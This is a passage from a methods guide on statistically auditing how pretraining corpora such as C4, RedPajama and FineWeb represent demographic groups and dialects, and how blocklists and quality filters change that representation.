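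Intersections of groups are even rarer. If 1 percent of documents mention disabled people, 2 percent mention Muslims, and the mentions are independent, then 0.02 percent of documents contain both. Estimating that share to within 10 percent takes 1.9 million documents. Long documents tend to mention many groups, so the real share would probably be higher, but in many of those documents no single person would be both disabled and Muslim. Studying tone also takes a large sample. If about 30 percent of the passages that mention both groups are negative, an auditor needs some 320 such passages to measure that share to within 5 percentage points, and would have to sample 1.6 million documents to find them.

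### Documents that resemble each other

Pages on one website often share authors, subjects and templates. If one page on a lyrics site contains African American Language, others probably do too, so the tenth page from that site adds less information than a page from a new site. Statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

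design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of documents in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if documents in a cluster are no more alike than other documents, and 1 if all or none of the documents in each cluster have the property. Suppose an auditor samples 40 pages from each of 500 websites and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 20,000 pages are as informative as about 4,100 independent ones.

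How a corpus is stored can create clusters too. Common Crawl divides each snapshot into 100 segments and each segment into many files. In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022), Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel explained that the crawler keeps up to 100 or 200 addresses from one host together in a segment, because it has to look up the host and read its crawling rules before fetching any page. Software then shuffles the fetched pages of each segment among its files. A small website's pages may therefore all be in one segment, scattered among its files. Nagel advised selecting files at random to get a random sample.

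*Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) measured how well single segments represent four whole snapshots. When file types were ranked by frequency, the correlation between a segment's ranking and its snapshot's averaged about 0.93. But rare types could be distributed very unevenly across segments. One combination of declared and detected file type occurred 37,414 times in the August 2019 snapshot, an average of about 374 per segment. Segment 71 had 354 instances, segment 73 had two, and segment 72 had none among its roughly 30 million pages. File types don't indicate demographics, but text by a small community that writes on a few websites could be distributed just as unevenly.

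Clustering was less of a problem in Stranisci and Hardmeier's five samples, which gave nearly identical results although each came from only 20 Common Crawl files. The shuffling probably helped, and the groups were also common. Even the smallest had more than 5,000 mentions per sample. A property with a prevalence of 0.07 percent would appear in only about 72 of the roughly 103,000 documents in a sample, and chance alone could easily move that number by 17 in either direction. So agreement on common groups is not evidence that a sample is large enough for rare ones.

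### The intervals for four sampled corpora

Deas and colleagues sampled whole files from the four largest corpora in their study of African American Language. They computed a hash, a scrambled but reproducible code, from each file's web address, sorted the files by hash, and took them in that order until they had 250 gigabytes. This amounts to choosing files at random, and anyone can repeat the selection. They published a 99 percent interval for each corpus. The fourth column below gives the interval that the usual formula would produce if the documents were independent.

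| Corpus | Documents sampled | Published share and interval | Interval if independent | Share from published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million | 0.18% ± 0.09 | ± 0.0008 | 0.39% |
| Olmo-mix | 238 million | 0.02% ± 0.001 | ± 0.0002 | 0.13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million | 0.01% ± 0.004 | ± 0.0003 | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 38 million | 0.03% ± 0.005 | ± 0.0007 | 0.03% |

The published intervals for the last three corpora are about 4 to 16 times as wide as they would be if the documents were independent, which clustering could explain. The interval for RedPajama-v2 is about 110 times as wide. If clustering alone explained this, the design effect would be the square of that, about 12,000, and the 176 million documents would be as informative as 15,000 independent ones.

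A design effect of 12,000 is hard to believe. According to Together AI's *FAQ* (2024), RedPajama-v2 groups its files by snapshot, by language, by one of 5,000 shards, and by how closely the text resembles Wikipedia ("head", "middle" or "tail"). *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports 84 snapshots, five languages and 113.3 billion documents, or about 18,000 documents per file. With clusters of that size, the design effect requires an intraclass correlation of about 0.67, so nearly all the African American Language would have to be in a few files that contained little else. English files are larger, at about 69,000 documents each, but even if the sample contained only those, the correlation would have to be about 0.17, which is still very high for files that draw on many websites.

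Deas and colleagues do not give the formula for their intervals, so the cause is uncertain. The ± 0.09 may describe the variation among individual files, which is much larger than the variation in their average. It may also be a misprint, since it is the only one of the four intervals without a percent sign.

The counts for RedPajama-v2 imply a share of 0.39 percent, which is also outside the published interval of 0.09 to 0.27 percent. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged the percentages of individual files. If one file has 450 cases in 90,000 documents (0.5 percent) and another has 10 in 10,000 (0.1 percent), the average of the two percentages is 0.3, but the files together have 460 cases in 100,000 documents, or 0.46 percent. In RedPajama-v2, the large English files probably contain most of the cases, so giving every file equal weight would lower the result. The same explanation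 would fit Olmo-mix, which combines different kinds of sources.

Another possible explanation is the paper's second selection rule, which also accepts documents that score above 0.3 for African American Language when another label scores higher. Using that rule for the counts but not the percentages would produce a gap in the right direction, but DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb should then show a similar gap, and they do not. The conference version corrects another row, lowering the OpenWebText count from 2,684 documents in Deas and colleagues' earlier version to 858 (0.01 percent), but does not correct these two discrepancies.

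RedPajama-v2 may have a smaller share of African American Language than Dolma's 0.12 percent if the published interval is right, but more than three times Dolma's share if the counts are right. Auditors who sample whole files should publish the number of files as well as documents, and calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole files.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

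The share of documents a detector flags also differs from the true prevalence because the detector makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is another name for recall, and its specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. Every flagged document is either a real case or a false alarm, so

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

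Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade text, and a later section extends it to several categories at once.

When cases are rare, small changes in the false positive rate greatly change the estimated prevalence. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 0.15 percent of a corpus, the estimate is about 0.19 percent if there are no false positives, but zero if the false positive rate is 0.15 percent.

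| False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.063% |
| 0.14% | 0.013% |
| 0.16% | −0.013% |

Increasing the false positive rate by 0.04 percentage points reduces the estimate by four fifths. The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible for a prevalence. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, this happens whenever the observed share is below the false positive rate. An auditor can report zero instead, but should explain that false positives could account for every flag.

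Measuring a false positive rate of 0.10 percent to within 0.01 points would take about 384,000 hand-labeled documents that lack the property. With that much labor, the auditor could nearly estimate the prevalence directly.

Epidemiologists met this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a study of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5 percent of tests were positive before any correction (interval 1.11 to 1.97 percent). *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalyzed the data with several methods. When specificity was estimated from only 371 samples, all but one of the corrected intervals for prevalence included zero. Two false positives in 371 tests would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.9 percent, which is high enough to explain every positive result in the study.

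Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes the uncertainty in the detector's error rates:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, p is the share flagged among n documents, θ is the corrected prevalence, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People estimate q₁ from m₁ hand-labeled documents with the property and q₀ from m₀ without it. When θ is tiny, the third term is close to zero, so hand labels are most useful on documents without the property. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.8 has a denominator (before squaring) of only 0.2, which makes the standard error five times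 as large as it would be with a denominator of 1.

The formula treats documents as independent, but an auditor can account for clustering and detector error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of 82 scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The study estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 hand-labeled pairs. It then resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both rates and recomputing the corrected share. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. A corpus audit would resample websites or files instead of papers.

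This method assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the data, which is doubtful for a web corpus. A dialect classifier may rarely flag a recipe wrongly but often wrongly flag a list of rappers. Error rates measured on one kind of text can therefore give a badly wrong correction for another.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged text separately

An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by labeling separate samples of flagged and unflagged documents. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the corpus into parts (strata), samples each one, and weights each result by the size of its part.

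Suppose the detector above flags 150,000 documents, or 0.15 percent, in a corpus of 100 million. The auditor can afford 11,000 human labels and uses them as follows:

1. People read 1,000 random flagged documents and confirm 400. The flagged part therefore contains about 60,000 real cases, with a 95 percent interval from 55,000 to 65,000.
2. People read 10,000 random unflagged documents and find no case. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03 percent of the other 99.85 million documents, or about 30,000, may still be cases.
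3. Adding the two parts gives a total of roughly 55,000 to 95,000 cases, or a prevalence between 0.055 and 0.095 percent.

If the true prevalence were 0.075 percent, a simple random sample of 11,000 documents would contain about eight cases and give an interval of about 0.03 to 0.14 percent. The stratified design gives an interval less than half as wide for the same amount of reading. It also shows that the corpus contains tens of thousands of cases, which the correction formula could show only if the false positive rate were known very precisely.

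The second step also checks the detector's recall. The detector found about 60,000 cases and missed at most about 30,000, so its recall is probably at least two thirds. To show that recall is at least 90 percent, people would have to read about 45,000 unflagged documents without finding a case. A single case among the 10,000 sampled documents would change the result considerably, because it would stand for almost 10,000 documents in the corpus.

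Dividing the unflagged part further, for example by separating documents that scored just below the detector's threshold, makes missed cases easier to find but does little to rule out cases in the rest. If 850,000 documents fall into this near-threshold group and people confirm 30 cases in a sample of 2,000, the group contains about 12,750 cases that the detector missed. If people find no cases in a sample of 8,000 from the remaining 99 million documents, those documents could still contain up to 37,000.

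Each stratum also needs a weight equal to its share of the documents. Together AI describes the head, middle and tail of RedPajama-v2 as three equal parts, but Weber and colleagues count 80.5 billion of its 113.3 billion documents, or 71 percent, in the tail. If 0.3 percent of tail documents and 0.1 percent of the rest have some property, weighting the tail at one third gives an estimate of 0.17 percent instead of the correct 0.24 percent.

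The human labels can be wrong too, particularly in the unflagged text, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare (the prevalence effect). If readers overlook three in ten cases, the upper limit for missed documents in the worked example rises from 30,000 to about 43,000.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) studied remedies on a medical crowdsourcing platform. They kept the true share of positives at 20 percent but varied the share among the items on which labelers received feedback. They recommend adjusting that share, asking labelers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the responses. For a corpus audit, this suggests mixing known cases into the unflagged documents without telling the readers which ones. The auditor can then also measure how many of the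 known cases the readers miss.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of machine labels. An auditor runs a model on a large sample, has people label a small random part of it, and uses the difference between the two to correct the model's result:

estimate = human share in the small sample + λ × (machine share in the large sample − machine share in the small sample)

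The weight λ determines how much the machine labels count, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary estimate from human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. A systematic error affects both machine shares equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

Suppose a model labels a million passages about disabled people and classifies 30 percent as negative. People then label a random 1,000 of them.

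| | Model: negative | Model: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: negative | 190 | 30 | 220 |
| People: not negative | 100 | 680 | 780 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The human labels alone give an estimate of 22 percent, plus or minus 2.6 points. With λ = 1, the combined estimate is 22 + (30 − 29) = 23 percent, plus or minus 2.2 points. The most precise estimate uses λ = 0.61 and is 22.6 percent, plus or minus 1.9 points. The auditor would need about 1,800 human labels to get that precision without the model. The million machine labels alone would give an estimate with a margin of less than plus or minus 0.1 points, but it would be about 7 points too high.

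With the best λ and a very large machine-labeled sample, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between human and machine labels. In the example, r² is 0.45. If the machine labels contain no useful information, r² is 0, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that its sample-size formulas then reduce to the usual ones.

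The saving is smaller for rare properties. With a prevalence of 0.07 percent, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.10 percent, r² is 0.29. The number of human labels needed for an estimate within 10 percent falls from 550,000 to about 390,000, which is still far too many. A better approach is to use strata to find rare passages, then prediction-powered inference to measure how writers describe the people in them.

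An auditor can also have people label the documents the model is least sure about. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reviews methods of this kind. The auditor records each document's chance of selection and weights its label by the inverse, so a document with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. Every document must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss the errors the model makes with confidence. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) covers how to divide a fixed labeling budget when there are several groups to estimate.

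Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference works no matter how unevenly the model's errors are distributed, but the human-labeled passages must be a random sample of the corpus being audited. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from another corpus with a different prevalence, provided the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in such cases, while prediction-powered inference may not. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for an auditor who can sample the corpus directly, because drawing a random sample is easier than guaranteeing equal error rates across corpora.

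### Text that was never available

All these methods describe only the text the auditor can sample from. Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each website, so even a perfect sample of Common Crawl leaves out many pages on large sites. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what is written about a group across the web, but not to one who is studying only Common Crawl.

Missing text matters more when the model was trained on it. The corpus for Meta's first Llama model included Books3, a collection of books. Weber and colleagues put Books3 in their open reproduction of that corpus but later removed it because of copyright problems. An auditor who samples the current release in place of Llama's corpus will therefore learn nothing about how those books describe people.

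If 10 percent of a corpus's documents are unavailable and the prevalence in the rest is 0.07 percent, the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 0.063 to 10.063 percent. Labeling another million of the available documents would make the 0.07 percent estimate more precise but leave that range almost unchanged.

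## Measuring what filters removed

Text can also be missing because a developer filtered it out. An auditor can measure a filter's effect on each group by counting mentions before and after filtering with the same detector. This requires either both versions of the corpus or a copy of the filter to run on raw web pages. For each group,

removal rate = 1 − (mentions after / mentions before)

Every filter removes something, so a group's rate is informative only next to the rates of other groups. The balance between two groups, A and B, depends on how much of each survives:

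(A / B) after = (A / B) before × (1 − removal rate of A) / (1 − removal rate of B)

Suppose a filter removes 4 percent of the passages about women and 2 percent of those about men. The ratio of passages about women to passages about men falls by only 2 percent, because nearly all the text about both remains. If the filter removes 60 and 30 percent instead, the ratio falls by 43 percent. Passages about women are removed at twice the rate in both cases, so readers who are given only that comparison cannot determine how much the ratio changed.

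Running the same detector on the corpus before and after filtering cancels some of its errors, but only if it is equally accurate on removed and surviving text. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 passages before filtering and 600 after, which suggests a removal rate of 40 percent. If 80 percent of the 400 removed passages were correctly flagged but only 40 percent of the 600 survivors were, the filter removed 320 of 560 correctly flagged passages, or 57 percent. Human reviewers should therefore check samples of both the removed and the surviving flagged passages.

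### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without its blocklist and studied the 30 million documents the blocklist removed. They grouped a random sample of 100,000 of these into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the sampled documents, were largely sexual. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

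To see which groups the blocklist affected most, they calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) for removal instead of for associated words:

PMI(group, removal) = log₂ [P(removed | mentions the group) / P(removed)]

The blocklist removed about 7.6 percent of documents. A group's score would be 1 if the blocklist removed 15.2 percent of the documents that mention that group, and 3.7 if it removed all of them. Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest scores, above those for racial and ethnic groups.

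Document length may inflate these scores, because the removed documents were much longer than the rest, and a longer document is more likely to contain both an identity term and a blocked word. That alone could produce positive scores for many groups. It would not explain why sexual orientation ranks above race, unless documents that mention sexual orientation are longer than those that mention race. Comparing documents of similar length would show whether length explains the scores.

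Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents. They judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. If they read 50 documents for each word, the 95 percent intervals are about 13 to 35 percent and 24 to 50 percent, so the difference could be due to chance.

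The gaps between dialects were large:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

By the formula above, the number of African American Language documents per White-aligned document fell by 38 percent. The later counts by Deas and colleagues imply that the blocklist removed 37 percent of documents in the dialect, probably partly because it includes a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves. The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect were common. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are" were the most common of the detected constructions before filtering but much rarer afterward.

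These rates apply to documents that an error-prone dialect classifier labeled as African American Language. Annotators confirmed the dialect more often in removed documents than in surviving ones, so the removal rate for text actually written in the dialect may be higher than 42 percent. The table also does not quite match the document totals. White-aligned and "other" documents make up more than 99 percent of C4, so their rates imply that the blocklist removed about 6.3 percent of all documents, while the totals give 7.6 percent. Documents that the classifier could not score might explain the gap.

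The blocklist was the last step in making C4, and earlier rules removed about 96 percent of the documents that were filtered out. Dodge and colleagues did not break those earlier removals down by group, but they published the unfiltered documents, so another auditor could do this.

Some evidence also favors the blocklist. In the hand check, 78 percent of the documents for "lesbian" and 64 percent of those for "gay" were offensive or sexual, which is what C4's makers wanted to remove. Deas and colleagues' annotators rated texts as inappropriate or stereotyping more often in the version without the blocklist than in C4 itself. They seldom agreed on these ratings, but a list that contains slurs could plausibly have this effect. A filter can remove text about a group and still leave the remaining text less unfavorable to that group.

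Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists because hateful text can avoid bad words and harmless text can contain them. This is a good argument for a more accurate filter, but it does not show that C4 would have been better with all 30 million documents put back.

### Seven filters and the share of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier linked people's names in Common Crawl samples to a database of gender and origin, then ran seven filters on the same samples. Two filters were word lists: the C4 blocklist and HateBase, a list of slurs. Three were toxicity classifiers. The other two were quality classifiers that they trained to separate ordinary web pages from Wikipedia or from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit.

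| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
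| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| WebText quality classifier | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The last column follows from the removal rates and the number of mentions of each group before filtering. (The caption of the original table calls the rates percentages of sentences, but the text calls them percentages of mentions, and the calculation assumes the latter.)

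Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers cause a "systematic increase of underrepresentation of women". All five filters did lower women's share relative to men as a whole, but the effect was tiny. The largest drop, from the blocklist, was 0.3 percentage points. With Perspective, the gap between Western women and the other groups is about four mentions per sample. HateBase removed a slightly larger share of the mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

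The quality classifiers removed much more text and raised women's share. If a developer used the WebText classifier and then the blocklist, and the two worked independently, women would have about 24.4 percent of the mentions, more than before any filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this result less weight because quality classifiers detect toxic text poorly, so the loss of men is not a side effect of removing harmful passages. Their point about the cause is reasonable, but it does not change the makeup of the filtered corpus. Although women's share rose, the WebText classifier reduced mentions of women from about 27,500 to 18,400 per sample.

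The word lists and toxicity classifiers also removed text about some women more than others. Among Western women, they most often removed text about pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common before filtering. A filter can therefore have little effect on women's overall share but greatly reduce text about particular women. Some removals may be mistakes. One of the blocklist's five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name, and one of HateBase's was "married to".

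The blocklist's effect on C4 was probably larger than this test suggests. C4's makers dropped every document that contained a blocked word, while Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the sentences that contained one. Dropping whole documents removes more mentions, and it could widen or narrow the gap between women and men.

Their results also show that a quality filter is a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences but a larger share of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful (93.5 percent according to the paper's text, 90.5 percent according to its table). The WebText classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore left harmful sentences more common in the text than before, by about a quarter with the WebText classifier.

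Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found a larger effect on women in a collection of captioned images. The filter they studied keeps the 30 percent of images that best match their captions. Among about 11,000 images in which software detected one face, those labeled male outnumbered those labeled female by 42 percent before filtering and 64 percent after, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller. They also searched the captions with Dodge and colleagues' word list and found that those with LGBTQ terms passed the filter less often, although the filter was not designed to detect offensive text.

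### Quality filters and the people who write

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 was a classifier that favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They compared each school's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, with census data about its area.

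Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The score rose by one point for every 14 percentage points added to the urban share of the population, every 17 percentage points added to the share of adults with a degree, or every doubling of home values. Combining these effects, a school in a fully urban area where half of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than a school of the same size and type in a fully rural area where a fifth have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

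The subject of an article mattered more. The filter scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher than those about food. Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets, so the filter was not a test of accuracy.

Location is only indirect evidence about the writers. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used what people write about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, took one other page from each, and ran ten quality and English-language filters on those pages. Their results are relevant to religion and region, but they did not study race or gender because few "about" pages state them.

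Most of the filters were simulated at a strict setting, which keeps only the top 10 percent of pages, and a mild one, which removes only the bottom 10 percent. At the strict setting, an English-language classifier kept 32 percent of the pages from people who called themselves Christian and 31 percent from those who called themselves Catholic, about three times the overall rate. The classifier also gave high scores to blogs and to pages about books, so these results do not mean that it recognized people's religion.

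Another language classifier, in its mild setting, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. On others, the classifiers mistook English for another language because the text contained foreign names of people, places or products. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on the language filters after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic.

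Lucy and colleagues found that the filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, though they had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. A set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals' pages. The gap arose partly because many organizations' pages were product listings. An auditor who finds a gap between groups should therefore check whether it persists among pages on the same topic.

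The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites this study for the claim that quality filters "often systematically exclude both communities and discursive topics". "Exclude" is too strong for most of the evidence, which shows that filters removed some groups' pages at higher rates than others'.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including those used for Dolma and FineWeb-Edu. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier scored at 0.8 or more for African American Language, and an equal number that scored as high for White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. They standardized each filter's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then compared the two groups' averages.

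Thirteen of the 16 filters favored White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because White Mainstream English is common on Wikipedia.

The average scores show which texts a filter rated higher but not how many it would remove. A developer who drops only the lowest-scoring 5 percent of documents might remove similar shares of both groups even if the groups' averages differ. To estimate the loss, an auditor needs the developer's cutoff and the share of each group that scores below it.

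Some of the gap may also have little to do with dialect, because many of the high-scoring texts in C4 were lists of artists or search terms. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, filters may have given many texts low scores because they were lists.

Length is another possible cause, since the African American Language texts averaged about two thirds the length of the others. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages got higher scores from all but one of the classifiers and similar models they tested. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that newer quality classifiers also respond to irrelevant features such as length. A fairer test would use texts of equal length and have speakers of the dialect confirm its features in them.

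In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared three sources of African American Language. Eleven filters favored conversation transcripts over tweets and hip hop lyrics, and twelve favored tweets over lyrics. The filters tended to favor everyday speech, but few such transcripts are available online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's representation more than filtering does.

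### Newer tests

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people, and 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central Americans.

The published figures are calculated only from sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they are not removal rates and cannot show which group loses more text. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 99 of them because of the blocklist, and 1,000 about the second, 500 of them because of the blocklist. The method gives blocklist rates of 99 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second, although the blocklist flagged about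 1 percent of all sentences about the first group and 5 percent of those about the second.

The same study asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters had flagged. One of these sentences described an African American drag queen as among a film's most compelling characters. The researchers chose many of the 500 sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the share for all flagged text could be quite different. The filters also missed some toxic or demeaning content, which a model built to screen chatbot conversations found in 2,948 of the 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed.

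*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for region and cultural topic to two large web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The amount of text differs between regions by a factor of more than 100. Both corpora had already been through filters, so these counts cannot show how much of the imbalance the filters caused and how much was already on the web.

### When the text or the filter is unpublished

If a developer publishes the filter but not the unfiltered text, an auditor can often run the filter on the same Common Crawl snapshot, but the result may differ from the developer's. Lucy and colleagues point out that developers apply several filters in sequence and that how they prepare the text can affect each one. A blocklist removes less if an earlier step has already dropped most pornography, so an auditor cannot add up removal rates from separate tests.

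The original composition of a corpus can be almost impossible to recover from the filtered text alone. About a third of the English documents in C4's snapshot survived all the filters, and the dialect classifier labeled 0.07 percent of the survivors as African American Language. From these figures, an auditor would know only that the dialect's original share was between about 0.02 percent, if the filters removed none of it, and 67 percent, if they removed only documents in the dialect. Ruling out even the absurd upper figure requires evidence from outside the filtered corpus.

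An unpublished filter is harder to audit, even when its general type is known. An auditor can rebuild it, as Gururangan and colleagues did, but has to guess any details the developer left out, such as the cutoff. Filters of the same type can also remove different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the FastText toxicity classifier flagged. Google's vague description of its Gemma filters could cover both a blocklist that slightly lowers women's share of mentions and a quality classifier that raises it, so an auditor could not predict even the direction of the effect from that description alone.

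## What source lists and mixture tables leave open

A developer who withholds a corpus may still publish a list of its sources or a table of its mixture. Neither reveals how often the text mentions a group or how writers describe its members. If w is a source's share of the training tokens and p is the prevalence of some property in that source, the prevalence in the whole mixture is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

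A mixture table gives only the weight of each source. Suppose a corpus is 60 percent web pages and 40 percent books, and an auditor knows only that mentions of disabled people account for 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the tokens in the web pages and 0.05 to 0.5 percent of those in the books. The figure for the whole corpus could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.38 percent, even though the auditor knows the weights exactly.

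Estimating p from another collection with the same label is often misleading, because collections with the same label can contain very different text.

### Differences between and within sources

Dodge and colleagues found that the share of positive words near "Jewish" and "Arab" varies widely between two news websites in C4. They chose these groups because a model trained on C4 treated them very differently.

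| Text | Positive share near "Jewish" | Positive share near "Arab" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 points |
| New York Times | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 points |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 points |

A source list might label both the Times and Al Jazeera "news". An auditor who used the Times as a proxy for Al Jazeera would overestimate the positive share by 27 to 32 percentage points and expect a gap between the two groups that is absent from Al Jazeera's text. Al Jazeera's low figures for both groups may simply reflect how much it reports on wars. Each figure is also an average over a whole website, and a newspaper's restaurant reviews probably differ from its war reporting as much as one newspaper differs from another.

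The results for the two websites are less certain than those for C4 as a whole. Each is based on between 1,600 and 7,900 positive and negative words, compared with millions for the full corpus. If every word were independent, the margin of error for the Al Jazeera gap would be about 3 points either way. The real margin is wider because words from the same article tend to share a subject.

The size of the gap also depends on the word list. The gap in C4 shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.0 with the VADER dictionary and to 1.4 with a short list that Dodge and colleagues compiled by hand. It favors "Jewish" with all three lists, so its direction is better established than its size. For the two websites, Dodge and colleagues used only the list that gave the largest gap in C4.

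A corpus can show a gap between two groups even when none of its sources does. Suppose that 75 percent of the words counted near either "Jewish" or "Arab" are positive in general web text, and 43 percent are positive in war reporting. If war reporting supplies 5 percent of the words counted near "Jewish" and 30 percent of those near "Arab", the overall positive shares are 73.4 and 65.4 percent, a gap of 8 points, which is about the size of the one in C4. To find out whether this explains the real gap, an auditor would have to count each group's mentions separately in each kind of source. Counts from the Times and Al Jazeera are not enough to answer this, because together they supply less than 1 percent of the words in the C4 count.

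### Filters, repetition and versions

Developers can start from the same source and end up with very different text. For each corpus, Deas and colleagues list the share of documents that comes from Common Crawl and the share that their classifier labeled as African American Language.

| Corpus | From Common Crawl | Classified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 78% | 0.12% |
| RedPajama | 88% | 0.007% |
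| RefinedWeb | 100% | 0.12% |
| C4 | 100% | 0.07% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 100% | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 100% | 0.0009% |

The last four rows would look identical in a table of sources, but the highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Even without FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, the figures differ by a factor of 12. The classifier makes many mistakes, and differences in its accuracy may explain some of the variation. Still, an auditor who knew only that a corpus came from Common Crawl would not know which figure to use.

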